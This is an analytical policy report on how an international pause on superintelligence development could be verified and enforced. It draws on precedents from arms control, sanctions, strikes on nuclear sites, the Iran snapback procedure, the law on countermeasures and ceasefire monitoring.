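| Heaviest economic penalty | Complete isolation | Sanctions, with no fixed scale |
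| Use of force | Self-defence claim in extreme cases | Limited cyber and military action as a last resort |

### Trade rules that brought countries into earlier treaties

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for trade penalties against non-members. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members and, later, exporting the chemicals to them. They also banned imports from non-members of certain products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans. Non-members that could show they were following the rules could keep trading. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

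Trade restrictions were only one reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol. Companies also developed substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to help pay for the switch in developing countries. China and India joined within the next two years. No known substitute for superintelligence would give a government the same military advantage, so an AI coalition would have to rely more heavily on penalties.

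The protocol also had a stricter rule for taking effect than the middle-power agreement. It required at least eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. This ensured that the coalition controlled most of the market it regulated. GDP and population thresholds would not ensure the same for AI. India and the EU would bring in the Netherlands and its lithography machines, but not Taiwan's factories, South Korea's memory or most of the world's AI chips. A better rule might also require members to together control several of the supply chain's chokepoints.

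Import bans would also be harder to apply to AI than to the chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains a banned coolant. The protocol's members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Many of the most valuable products of a forbidden AI model would present the same problem, because a drug or a piece of software designed with the model's help needn't contain any trace of it.

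The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, divides chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and commercial uses. It bans members from trading the most dangerous group with non-members and, since April 2000, the second group as well. To sell non-members chemicals from the third group, which industry uses in large quantities, members must obtain a certificate that the buyer won't use them to make weapons.

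These rules influenced even the United States. American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if their country stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate to ratify, which it did five days before the convention took effect. But the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so the trade rules only had to overcome opposition to a treaty that fitted existing policy. Egypt and North Korea have never joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified, evidently because their security mattered more to them than the possible loss of some chemical trade.

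A ban on chip sales to non-members resembles these precedents because it restricts trade in what the treaty controls. Full economic isolation goes much further. Neither treaty required its members to stop buying a superpower's cars, food or oil, so neither is evidence that members would do so.

### Sanctions deter some states before they begin

Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that governments consider the risk of sanctions before they start a nuclear weapons programme, and that those with most to lose never start if the threat is believable. These successes go uncounted because no sanctions are imposed. He therefore considers the poor reputation of sanctions in nuclear policy misleading, since it comes from the countries that suffer the heaviest ones, such as North Korea, which have often kept their programmes.

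Counting only the sanctions that were imposed can greatly understate how well a sanctions policy works. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb, and the threat of sanctions dissuades 14 of them. The other six go ahead, and sanctions later persuade one to stop. The success rate for imposed sanctions is one in six, although the policy prevented or ended 15 of the 20 programmes.

Miller tested the argument with a statistical analysis of which states pursued nuclear weapons, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of France, Taiwan and Pakistan. He compared the periods before and after the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made sanctions much more likely. Consistent with the argument, countries that depended on the United States for trade or security became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes afterwards. The states that still pursued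 weapons were mostly isolated ones with little to lose from sanctions. Sanctions rarely stopped a programme that was already under way.

The evidence isn't conclusive. Dependence on the United States can expose a country to sanctions, but it can also reduce the country's desire for nuclear weapons if it comes with military protection. Some of the restraint that Miller attributes to the threat of sanctions may therefore come from alliances. Many of the alliances were decades older than the sanctions laws, which helps to separate the two effects, but other things also changed in the 1970s, including the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

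If the finding holds for AI, sanctions should work best against middle-sized countries that are considering hosting a prohibited project, especially those that trade heavily with the coalition. They should work worst against the United States and China, which depend least on others. A pause might officially end both countries' frontier programmes, but the researchers, chips and models would remain. A government that broke the pause would be resuming a programme, the situation in which Miller finds sanctions least effective.

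A pause also has less room for failure than nuclear policy. The earlier treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons. The world has so far survived those four exceptions, but a single exception to a pause could be fatal if superintelligence is as dangerous as the drafters believe.

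### Picking off members one at a time

A superpower can break up a coalition of middle powers without defeating every member. It can offer one member an exemption from tariffs, threaten to withdraw its defence guarantee from another, and wait for the rest to lose confidence.

The response to Donald Trump's tariffs suggests that a powerful state can use economic threats to keep other countries from uniting against it. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada all faced American tariff threats and failed to resist them together. Nagy, in *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure*, describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma with several players, in which each does better by making its own deal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that dealing with the immediate threat left governments little time to plan alternatives. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister,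 Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together. In July, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, replied to such ideas that these countries have no coherent basis for an alignment. Colby works for one of the governments that a coalition would be trying to restrain, but the countries' failure to resist the tariffs together supports his view.

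Suppose ten countries form a coalition that needs eight members to succeed. Success is worth 5 to each of the ten, including any that leave, and the superpower can impose a penalty of 3 on each country that stays. A member that expects the other nine to stay gets 5 by leaving and only 2 by staying. If it expects the coalition to collapse regardless of its choice, it gets 0 by leaving and loses 3 by staying. Staying is better only if exactly seven others stay, because its own decision then determines whether the coalition succeeds.

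The coalition could change this by penalizing members that leave. The penalty would have to be larger than 3, so the coalition would have to threaten its members with more than the superpower does. When a critic raised the problem of bilateral pressure in an online discussion of the middle-power agreement, one of the drafters conceded that the first version hadn't addressed it and suggested very heavy penalties for defection. But the remaining members would also lose trade by imposing those penalties, and a coalition that had already collapsed couldn't impose them.

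The drafter put more weight on conviction, arguing that a government won't give up its best defence for lower tariffs if it regards superintelligence as a threat to its survival or expects to become a powerless dependency of the winner. That is probably true if the government is really convinced. The tariff dispute involved no comparable threat, so it may understate how firmly such a government would resist. But few governments publicly describe superintelligence in those terms today, and a coalition would need many of them to do so at once.

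Compensation might keep members together more cheaply than punishment. In the example, members that the superpower had left alone could fund a payment of 3 to each member under pressure. Members would still be tempted to let others do the work, but the superpower could no longer ruin one country as a warning to the rest. Under the middle-power agreement, members promise to share the costs of retaliation, but a superpower can concentrate its tariffs on whichever country it likes, so sharing those costs would require transfers of money.

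Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that middle powers do almost the opposite. It expects American companies to build superintelligence and thinks allied democracies should help the United States beat China, using America's need for their help to bargain for a better position. A country can't easily follow both strategies, because both use the same leverage. If the Netherlands promised ASML's machines to an American project in return for a share of the benefits, it could no longer credibly threaten to withhold them from that project for breaking a pause.

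### The threat to sabotage a breakout

In 2025 AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that rival states could soon deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, even without a treaty. A state that saw a rival approaching a monopoly could sabotage the project, covertly or by destroying its facilities, and this threat would keep states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities.

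Sabotage could help enforce a pause against a government that would accept any economic loss, because it prevents the violator from winning. However, the extended version of Gan's model requires sabotage to have a roughly 90% chance of success. Even a successful attack, like a shutdown by a host country, might only cause a delay if the developer had copies of the AI model elsewhere.

The threat also depends on the rival noticing the project in time. If AI takes over AI research gradually, over months or years, China would probably have time to notice an American breakthrough coming and respond, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. A sudden jump from a new algorithm could catch China unprepared, though IAPS thinks this would be surprising given how steady progress has been. IAPS also suggests that China might not attack at all. Even superintelligence might struggle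 to overcome nuclear deterrence, which would make an American lead less threatening and a war to prevent it harder to justify.

The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is weakest when a government must decide whether to attack. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but under MAIM a government would have to attack first, based on an estimate of what an unfinished AI system might become. Two governments could honestly disagree about whether a project had crossed the line, and the one under attack would see the attack as an unprovoked act of war. *The Manhattan Trap* lists conflict between great powers as one of the main dangers of a race to superintelligence, and a standing threat of sabotage makes that danger more immediate.

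Middle powers are poorly placed to make such threats. Some have nuclear weapons, but a nuclear threat can't be carried out in stages, and a superpower might not believe that France or Britain would risk destruction to stop a training run. The drafter who answered critics of the middle-power agreement hopes economic penalties would at least slow a superpower down while the coalition prepared a stronger military deterrent. Other countries could also become targets. If an American company broke the pause in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, attacking the project would mean attacking the United Arab Emirates.

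All of this assumes that a dangerous project needs large facilities that others can find. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let actors build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Airstrikes and embargoes would then be of little use, because the enforcers wouldn't know where the project was.

### What attacks on nuclear sites achieved

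On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that hadn't yet begun operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concludes that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route to a bomb, but also set off a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before. That programme was badly run, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. It took the 1991 Gulf War and the intrusive inspections that followed to dismantle the programme. Supporters of the attack can point out that Iraq had no bomb when it went to war in 1991, although nobody knows whether it would have had one without the attack.

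Iran is a more recent and more worrying case. The United States and Israel reportedly destroyed many of its uranium centrifuges with the Stuxnet cyberweapon around 2010, but Iran later built a much larger enrichment programme. Israel bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, and American aircraft struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. American officials estimated the strikes had set the programme back about two years, while a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay at a few months. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said they had delayed Iran "considerably" but that it could rebuild. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile verification* notes that the agency had seen no sign of a systematic weapons programme before the attacks.

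The strikes also ended most of the inspections. IAEA inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily before the strikes, but have since had no access to the three bombed sites, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. As of November 2026, the agency can't say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium are, which would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) cautions that a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. However, other governments can't rule out diversion and may assume it has happened.

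A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the attackers again hit nuclear facilities. The heaviest fighting ended in April without an agreement on Iran's nuclear work. Iran now argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their attacks, since both rounds followed critical IAEA findings. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. When Grossi addressed the Council in late October, Russia and China voted against putting the subject on the agenda but couldn't block it, as Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports.

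Attacking data centres to enforce an AI pause could cause the same loss of information. Chips are easier to move than centrifuges, and copies of a model are easier still. After an attack on its declared data centres, a country would have strong reason to scatter its remaining hardware and expel the inspectors. The attack might stop one project but make the next one much harder to detect and deter.

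Countries might also refuse inspections from the start if they thought the results would help someone choose targets. MIRI's draft does little to reduce this concern, because the technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns, including inspection results, and Article XII allows either of them to attack. To join, a non-nuclear state would have to trust both governments with a detailed list of its data centres.

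The second Iran war also harmed countries that had tried to stay out of it. Iran fired missiles and drones at several Arab states that hosted American forces, and hit airports, hotels and energy plants. A government that let its territory be used for an operation against a prohibited AI project would have to expect similar attacks.

### The law on force and countermeasures

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself. Article 51 recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments believe that a state may also use force before an attack, but only if it is imminent. The classic standard, from a dispute between Britain and the United States over the steamship *Caroline* in 1837, requires a danger that leaves no choice of means and no moment for deliberation.

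A training run that will take another four months doesn't meet that standard, and the people running it may not intend to harm anyone. Both draft agreements try to solve this by declaring that work on superintelligence is itself a threat that can justify self-defence. Scher and colleagues also appeal to longstanding precedent, but when Israel claimed self-defence for its attack on the Osirak reactor, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter.

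Members of an agreement can promise not to complain when one of them uses force against another. They can't give up the rights of a country that never joined, and the UN Charter prevails over any other treaty that conflicts with it. If the United States and China agreed, the Security Council could authorise force against a non-member, which would remove the legal problem. It couldn't authorise force against either of them, since both have a veto.

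The law gives outsiders more room to use economic pressure. A state may respond to another state's breach of its obligations with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a trade agreement. Countermeasures must be proportionate, aim to bring the violator back into compliance and involve no force. The UN's International Law Commission set out these rules in 2001, and courts often rely on them, although they aren't a treaty.

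Normally only an injured state may take countermeasures. But when one state's breach of an obligation radically changes the position of all the others, the International Law Commission counts every state bound by that obligation as injured. Its standard example is a disarmament treaty. An AI pause would almost certainly qualify, so Japan or Brazil, if it had joined the pause, could suspend trade commitments to a violator without showing that the breach had harmed it in particular. The Commission deliberately left open whether states that aren't injured may do the same. Some have acted as if they may, most prominently when countries that Russia hadn't attacked froze the Russian central bank's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine.

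A country that never joined the pause hasn't broken it, so members couldn't use countermeasures against it on that ground. They could still refuse to sell it chips or issue visas to its citizens, as long as no other treaty required them to. A full embargo would be more vulnerable to challenge, because World Trade Organization members have promised not to discriminate against one another and would have to rely on an exception for national security. An agreement could avoid some of these problems by persuading countries that refuse full membership to accept a few basic limits, such as not hosting large training runs. If one of those countries then broke a limit it had accepted, members would have a breach to respond to.

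## How a suspected breach becomes a penalty

Before outsiders can suspend trade with a country for breaking a pause, inspectors or intelligence agencies have to notice a sign of a possible breach, confirm that one occurred and work out who is responsible. A council or a government then has to choose a penalty, unless the agreement already specifies one, and suppliers or hosts have to carry it out. If the violator resumes complying, someone must also decide when to end the penalty.

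Research on AI agreements has focused on the early steps. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, don't specify what should happen after inspectors detect a violation. In the cases of Syria and Iran, though, most of the delay came after the breach was discovered.

### The first signal

Many kinds of evidence could start an investigation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists documents from companies that supply data centres, satellite and infrared images, news reports and social media posts. A developer's own declarations might also prompt one, for example if a large AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, some for finding covert projects and others for monitoring declared organisations.

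Whistleblowers and interviews may be the best sources of evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect them to work well because they can expose almost any kind of violation, from hidden chips to forbidden research. MIRI's draft treaty would offer informants and their families asylum and cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a breach.

Finding the chips is harder. Epoch AI used public records and satellite images to identify facilities that hold only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It was looking only for large sites, so a determined intelligence agency could surely find more. Owners are easier to identify. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to specific companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But investigators who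 know which company bought a chip may still not know which building it is in.

Satellites can reliably pick out data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A government might be able to hide a larger site if it tried. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

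At 40% of their maximum speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. A run a hundred times larger would take them nearly ten months. Satellites therefore can't enforce the legal limit, but informants and investigators would have months to expose a run that large on a site of that size.

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 wouldn't fill the gap. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. The channel could help with accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign website, but a government that was deliberately breaking a pause wouldn't use it to report the breach.

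### Inspectors inside the companies

Governments could get findings at known AI companies without new technology by placing inspectors on site. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) calls this whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside staff at each other's AI companies and data centres. They could question employees, examine the hardware, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they would not be allowed to change anything.

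Much of the evidence already exists, because AI companies log their experiments and record who uses their chips. AI agents could search the logs for suspicious entries, which inspectors would then check. Inspectors could also enforce more specific rules than a compute limit, for example by examining the largest computing jobs to see whether AI systems were doing research on their successors.

Inspectors would learn valuable secrets, which would probably help the follower catch up, as would Plan A's openness about research methods. AI Frontiers argues that inspection would change little because foreign spies can steal those secrets anyway. That seems to understate the risk, since a spy gets some of the code some of the time, while an inspector with full access could read all of it. AI Frontiers also cites the American and Soviet inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads, but they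 could do that without learning how to build them.

Using inspectors from neutral countries would reduce how much information leaks to the rival, though a United Nations brief warns that it is hard to find a third party that everyone trusts. Donald Trump has also rejected this kind of openness. In September he said of America's lead in AI, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

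Whole-lab inspection wouldn't find a secret laboratory, so it would need to be combined with chip tracking. But if a government sent the inspectors home, every supplier and host country would get a very clear signal the same day, without having to understand a training log.

### How much proof is enough

MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Suppose inspectors use all 20, each at a different site, and only one site has broken the rules. If they detect 90% of breaches and wrongly accuse 5% of innocent sites, they can expect an average of 0.9 correct findings and 0.95 wrong ones. Penalizing every finding would therefore lead to slightly more wrongful penalties than justified ones.

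Inspectors could reduce false accusations by requiring a second, independent check to agree with the first. If the second check caught 80% of real breaches and wrongly flagged 5% of innocent sites, 94% of findings would be correct. But inspectors would miss 28% of real breaches instead of 10%, and they would need more time.

An agreement can avoid choosing between these standards by requiring less proof for milder penalties. One positive check might be enough to switch off the suspected chips for two weeks, while sanctions might require both. The draft by Scher and colleagues already contains a rule of the milder kind, which requires no proof of a violation. If its technical body can't tell whether chips are doing prohibited work, the chips have to stay off, under observation, until it can.

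Such a rule could set a numerical threshold. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which data centres keep a record of what their chips have done, and inspectors verify enough of the entries to show that the unverified chip time is too short for a forbidden training run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% of maximum speed. An agreement could therefore require chips to be shut off whenever a developer can't account for that much time.

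However, missing records don't prove guilt. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed weapons it had never declared, without keeping full records, and for the next decade it couldn't convince inspectors that the weapons were gone. A gap in a register is a good reason to stop the chips and investigate, but not to impose an embargo.

### Who did it, and who may say so

Several countries may share responsibility for an AI breach. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each state responsible for what happens on its own territory, but outsiders would still have to decide whether all three governments knew and which of them to punish.

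The evidence may also be secret. Intelligence agencies commonly share information on the condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without permission. MIRI's draft guarantees only the United States and China full access to the technical body's information. If the United States accused China, the Dutch or Emirati government might have to cut off a major customer based on an American briefing. States that have promised to act on a breach should insist on seeing the inspectors' own reports.

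Even a technically sound investigation can stall if a powerful state doesn't want the answer. On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin within a month, but their mandate didn't let them say who had used it. By then the United States had threatened to bomb Syria, and on 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons instead. The Security Council endorsed the plan on 27 September. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country on 23 June 2014.

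That fast and useful work was possible because Russia, Syria's protector, wanted it to succeed. But the Council's resolution only promised penalties for non-compliance, and imposing them would take another vote, which Russia could veto.

Chlorine attacks in Syria began in 2014. In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's support, set up a joint investigation with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify those responsible. The investigation blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for others. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria. On 4 April that year a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate on 24 October, and two days later they attributed the attack to the government. Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate in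 November, and the investigation closed.

OPCW members got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation assign blame itself. Its new team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW a year later, about four years after the attacks. That penalty was unlikely to deter a government at war.

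An AI agreement should therefore give its investigators, from the beginning, the power to name a violator and long-term funding that no single state can cut off. MIRI's draft falls short because the two superpowers can veto even challenge inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

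### Deciding on the penalty

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. A special commission called UNSCOM supervised their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. The inspections led to the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions, but when Iraq obstructed the inspectors, they could only report it to the Council and hope that its members would agree on a response.

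By 1997 the Council's members no longer agreed. In October they only threatened to ban some Iraqi officials from travelling, and five of the 15 members abstained, including France, Russia and China. Six days later Iraq ordered the American inspectors to leave. It ended all cooperation with UNSCOM in October 1998. The inspectors withdrew in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and none returned for almost four years. Press reports in early 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq made it even harder for the Council to agree again.

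In 1997 members of the Security Council were too divided to punish Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors. In 2003 two of those members, the United States and Britain, acted without the Council's agreement and invaded Iraq to remove weapons that inspectors hadn't found. The inspectors had asked for more time to look, and the weapons turned out not to exist.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to keep a Security Council veto from blocking penalties. The Council lifted its sanctions, but any participant in the agreement could start a "snapback" process to restore them by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia could veto new sanctions, but vetoing this resolution would have brought the old ones back.

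The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was observing the main limits. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had exceeded its limit on enriched uranium, and within days Iran was also enriching uranium beyond the permitted level. Britain, France and Germany began the agreement's dispute procedure in January 2020 but didn't take it to the Security Council. They still hoped to save the agreement, and Iran was threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

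That August the United States tried to trigger the snapback itself. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that a country that had left the agreement couldn't use its procedures, and almost every government ignored the US announcement that the sanctions were back.

The three European governments notified the Council on 28 August 2025, after Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Their power to restore sanctions was due to expire on 18 October. They offered to postpone if Iran resumed talks, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its enriched uranium. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. On 26 September a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned the next day, New York time.

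The snapback procedure took 30 days, as planned, but by then more than six years had passed since Iran exceeded the uranium limit. Reversing the veto stopped any permanent member of the Security Council from blocking the return of sanctions, but the governments that could start the process were still reluctant to do so. It also couldn't make countries apply the sanctions. Russia and China called the snapback invalid and refused to recognise it.

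### Four ways to decide

The table compares the main ways of deciding on a penalty.

| Rule | Speed | False alarms | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Immediate once inspectors report | Lead straight to a penalty | Anyone who controls or falsifies the finding controls the penalty |
| Majority vote | Weeks to years | Members can question the evidence | Powerful states can pressure or buy voters |
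| Ordinary veto | Often no decision | Rarely lead to a penalty if the accused has a protector | Great powers protect themselves and their allies |
| Individual discretion | Days | Depend on one government's judgement | A government can use a weak accusation as an excuse |

Individual discretion was by far the fastest route to a penalty in Syria. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, while the joint investigation took almost seven months to reach the same conclusion that the Syrian government was responsible. Individual discretion is faster because it skips the step at which other governments could find a mistake. In 2003, the United States led an invasion of Iraq over stockpiles of banned weapons that turned out not to exist.

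A snapback mixes these rules. In the Iranian case, one government could trigger the process by complaining, and the penalty then followed automatically unless the Council stopped it. If an AI agreement copied this exactly, the United States could impose a penalty on China just by accusing it and vetoing any reprieve, and China could do the same to the United States. A safer version would begin the process only after the technical body had reported a breach, and would let a large majority of members cancel the penalty, with no vetoes. The accused would then need to persuade most of the other states to cancel the penalty, and an accuser would need the same support to override inspectors who had found no breach.

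The hard part is getting the United States and China to sign. In 2015 Russia accepted a snapback provision that could restore sanctions on Iran, but no permanent member of the Security Council has accepted one against itself. The United States and China may only let others impose milder penalties on them automatically.

### Adding up the delays

In Gan's model, a follower that breaks out at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch the paused leader. That falls to 8.6 months if it breaks out a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it breaks out after two years. A response has to take effect before the follower catches up. The table gives three possible timelines, in months, all assuming that the first signal comes three months into the breakout.

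| Route | First signal | Finding and attribution | Decision | Effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Snapback | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Improvised | 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 13 |

On the prepared route, the violator uses all five days that MIRI's draft allows for an explanation. Inspectors then get access within 24 hours, as the draft requires, and reach a finding about a week later. The penalty is automatic: either a host cuts the power or the chips' weekly licences run out. The snapback route uses the Iranian procedure's 30 days for the decision and assumed figures for the other steps. On the improvised route, attribution takes as long as it did after Khan Shaykhun, and the decision takes about 65 days, as the Iranian procedure does if a complaint also goes through the earlier dispute stages.

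The prepared response arrives in time at all three dates. The snapback is fast enough at the start of the pause and after one year, but after two years it arrives more than a month too late. The improvised response is always too late. All three responses would be slower if outsiders relied on a penalty that works gradually, such as refusing to service chipmaking machines.

But three months is an optimistic guess for how long the first signal takes. In Gan's baseline, inspectors take 18 months on average to find a breakout at the highest rate of monitoring that both countries would pay for. The next table uses that rate to give the chance that the entire response is complete in time.

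| Delay after the first signal | 12-month window | 8.6-month window | 5.7-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 38% | 27% |
| 0.75 months (prepared) | 46% | 35% | 24% |
| 4 months (snapback) | 36% | 23% | 9% |
| 10 months (improvised) | 11% | 0% | 0% |

These delays apply to the outsiders. The injured country could restart its own development sooner if it were willing to join a dangerous race. If it isn't, the outside penalty has to deter the violator by itself, and a four-month delay means the penalty must be much larger. After two years of the pause, a penalty with a 9% chance of arriving in time would have to be about 7.6 in Gan's units to outweigh the gain from cheating. The countries in the model value survival and total control together at only 5. With the prepared response, the penalty would have to be about 2.9, which is still more than outsiders could easily impose.

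Better detection would help much more if the later steps were already fast. If inspectors took two months on average to find a breakout, and there were 5.7 months to respond, the prepared route would succeed 92% of the time and the snapback 58%. In Gan's model, both countries would pay for this only if monitoring were about nine times cheaper. Whole-lab inspection might come close to that cost at declared companies, because it uses records they already keep, but probably not at hidden sites.

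Gan also points out that a fixed deadline for responding to a breach becomes too long as chip stocks grow. A one-year deadline for detecting and responding to any breach is good enough when the pause begins. But if a follower breaks out at month 12 and inspectors notice ten months later, they have met the deadline even though the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they noticed. The agreement should shorten its deadlines over time as chip stocks grow, or the pause should end earlier.

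### Correction and the way back

A government needs some time to correct a breach, because the company responsible might have misunderstood a rule or hidden the project from it. In most arms-control disputes a month's grace would do little harm, but in an AI agreement it would use up about a sixth of a 5.7-month window. The agreement can avoid this by stopping the suspected chips first and allowing time for correction afterwards. The government could then investigate for a month without the forbidden model getting any closer to completion.

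The penalties could rise in stages. If a developer couldn't account for its chip time, the chips involved would be shut off while inspectors investigated. If the inspectors confirmed a forbidden run, or the government refused them access, suppliers would stop deliveries and cloud companies would stop renting to the developer. If the breach continued after the period allowed for correcting it, hosts would shut down the violator's other large clusters and members would impose sanctions. A government that openly announced a breakout would go straight to the last stage, since several warnings would only waste time.

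Returning to compliance takes more than switching off machines. Iran could dilute enriched uranium or ship it abroad, and inspectors could weigh what remained. They would have no comparable way to confirm that a developer had deleted every copy of a forbidden model, so the violator would have to offer something they could check, such as handing over chips or accepting permanent inspectors at its remaining data centres. These measures wouldn't remove the model, but they would limit how widely the violator could run it and how quickly it could train a successor.

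The violator also has to believe that the penalties will end if it complies. The oil embargo on Iraq could end only if the Security Council agreed, so the United States could use its veto to keep it in place indefinitely. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. After that, Saddam Hussein's government had little to gain from cooperating. Iran got a better offer in the 2015 nuclear deal, and the sanctions were lifted on 16 January 2016, the day inspectors confirmed that it had taken the required steps. But the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, which made later promises of sanctions relief harder to believe.

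MIRI's draft sets conditions for ending an attack or a seizure of chips, including certification that the dangerous activity has stopped or the verified surrender of the hardware. It doesn't set similar conditions for ending sanctions. Each penalty could expire after, say, 90 days unless the technical body reports that the breach is continuing. No single government could prolong the penalty out of hostility, and the violator couldn't wait for it to expire while continuing the forbidden work. If inspectors couldn't get in to check, the penalty would stay in place.

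## What ceasefires with outside guarantors show

A ceasefire poses much the same problem as an AI pause. In both, two rivals stop doing something that each might gain by resuming first, and neither can fully trust the other's promise. Outsiders have helped keep ceasefires since the 1940s, and political scientists have compared ceasefires with and without that help. None of this research concerns AI, so applying it to a pause requires inference.

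### Observing, separating, punishing and paying

Outsiders can observe a ceasefire, stand between the two forces, promise to punish a violation, or pay the two sides to comply.

Detecting violations is a smaller part of observers' work than one might expect, since an army already knows when it is under attack, as Fortna (2004) points out in *Interstate Peacekeeping*. But an aggressor usually blames the victim, and a neutral observer can say who started the fighting. A government that would look weak if it ignored a border incident can also file a complaint with the observers and wait for an investigation instead of shooting back.

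An observer's finding has little effect if nobody publishes it. In 1965 Pakistan violated the ceasefire in Kashmir by sending guerrillas across the line, and UN monitors reported the violation to New York. Secretary-General U Thant drafted a public report but withheld it after Pakistan objected, because he still wanted to be able to negotiate an end to the fighting. India concluded that it couldn't rely on the UN and stopped cooperating fully with the monitors.

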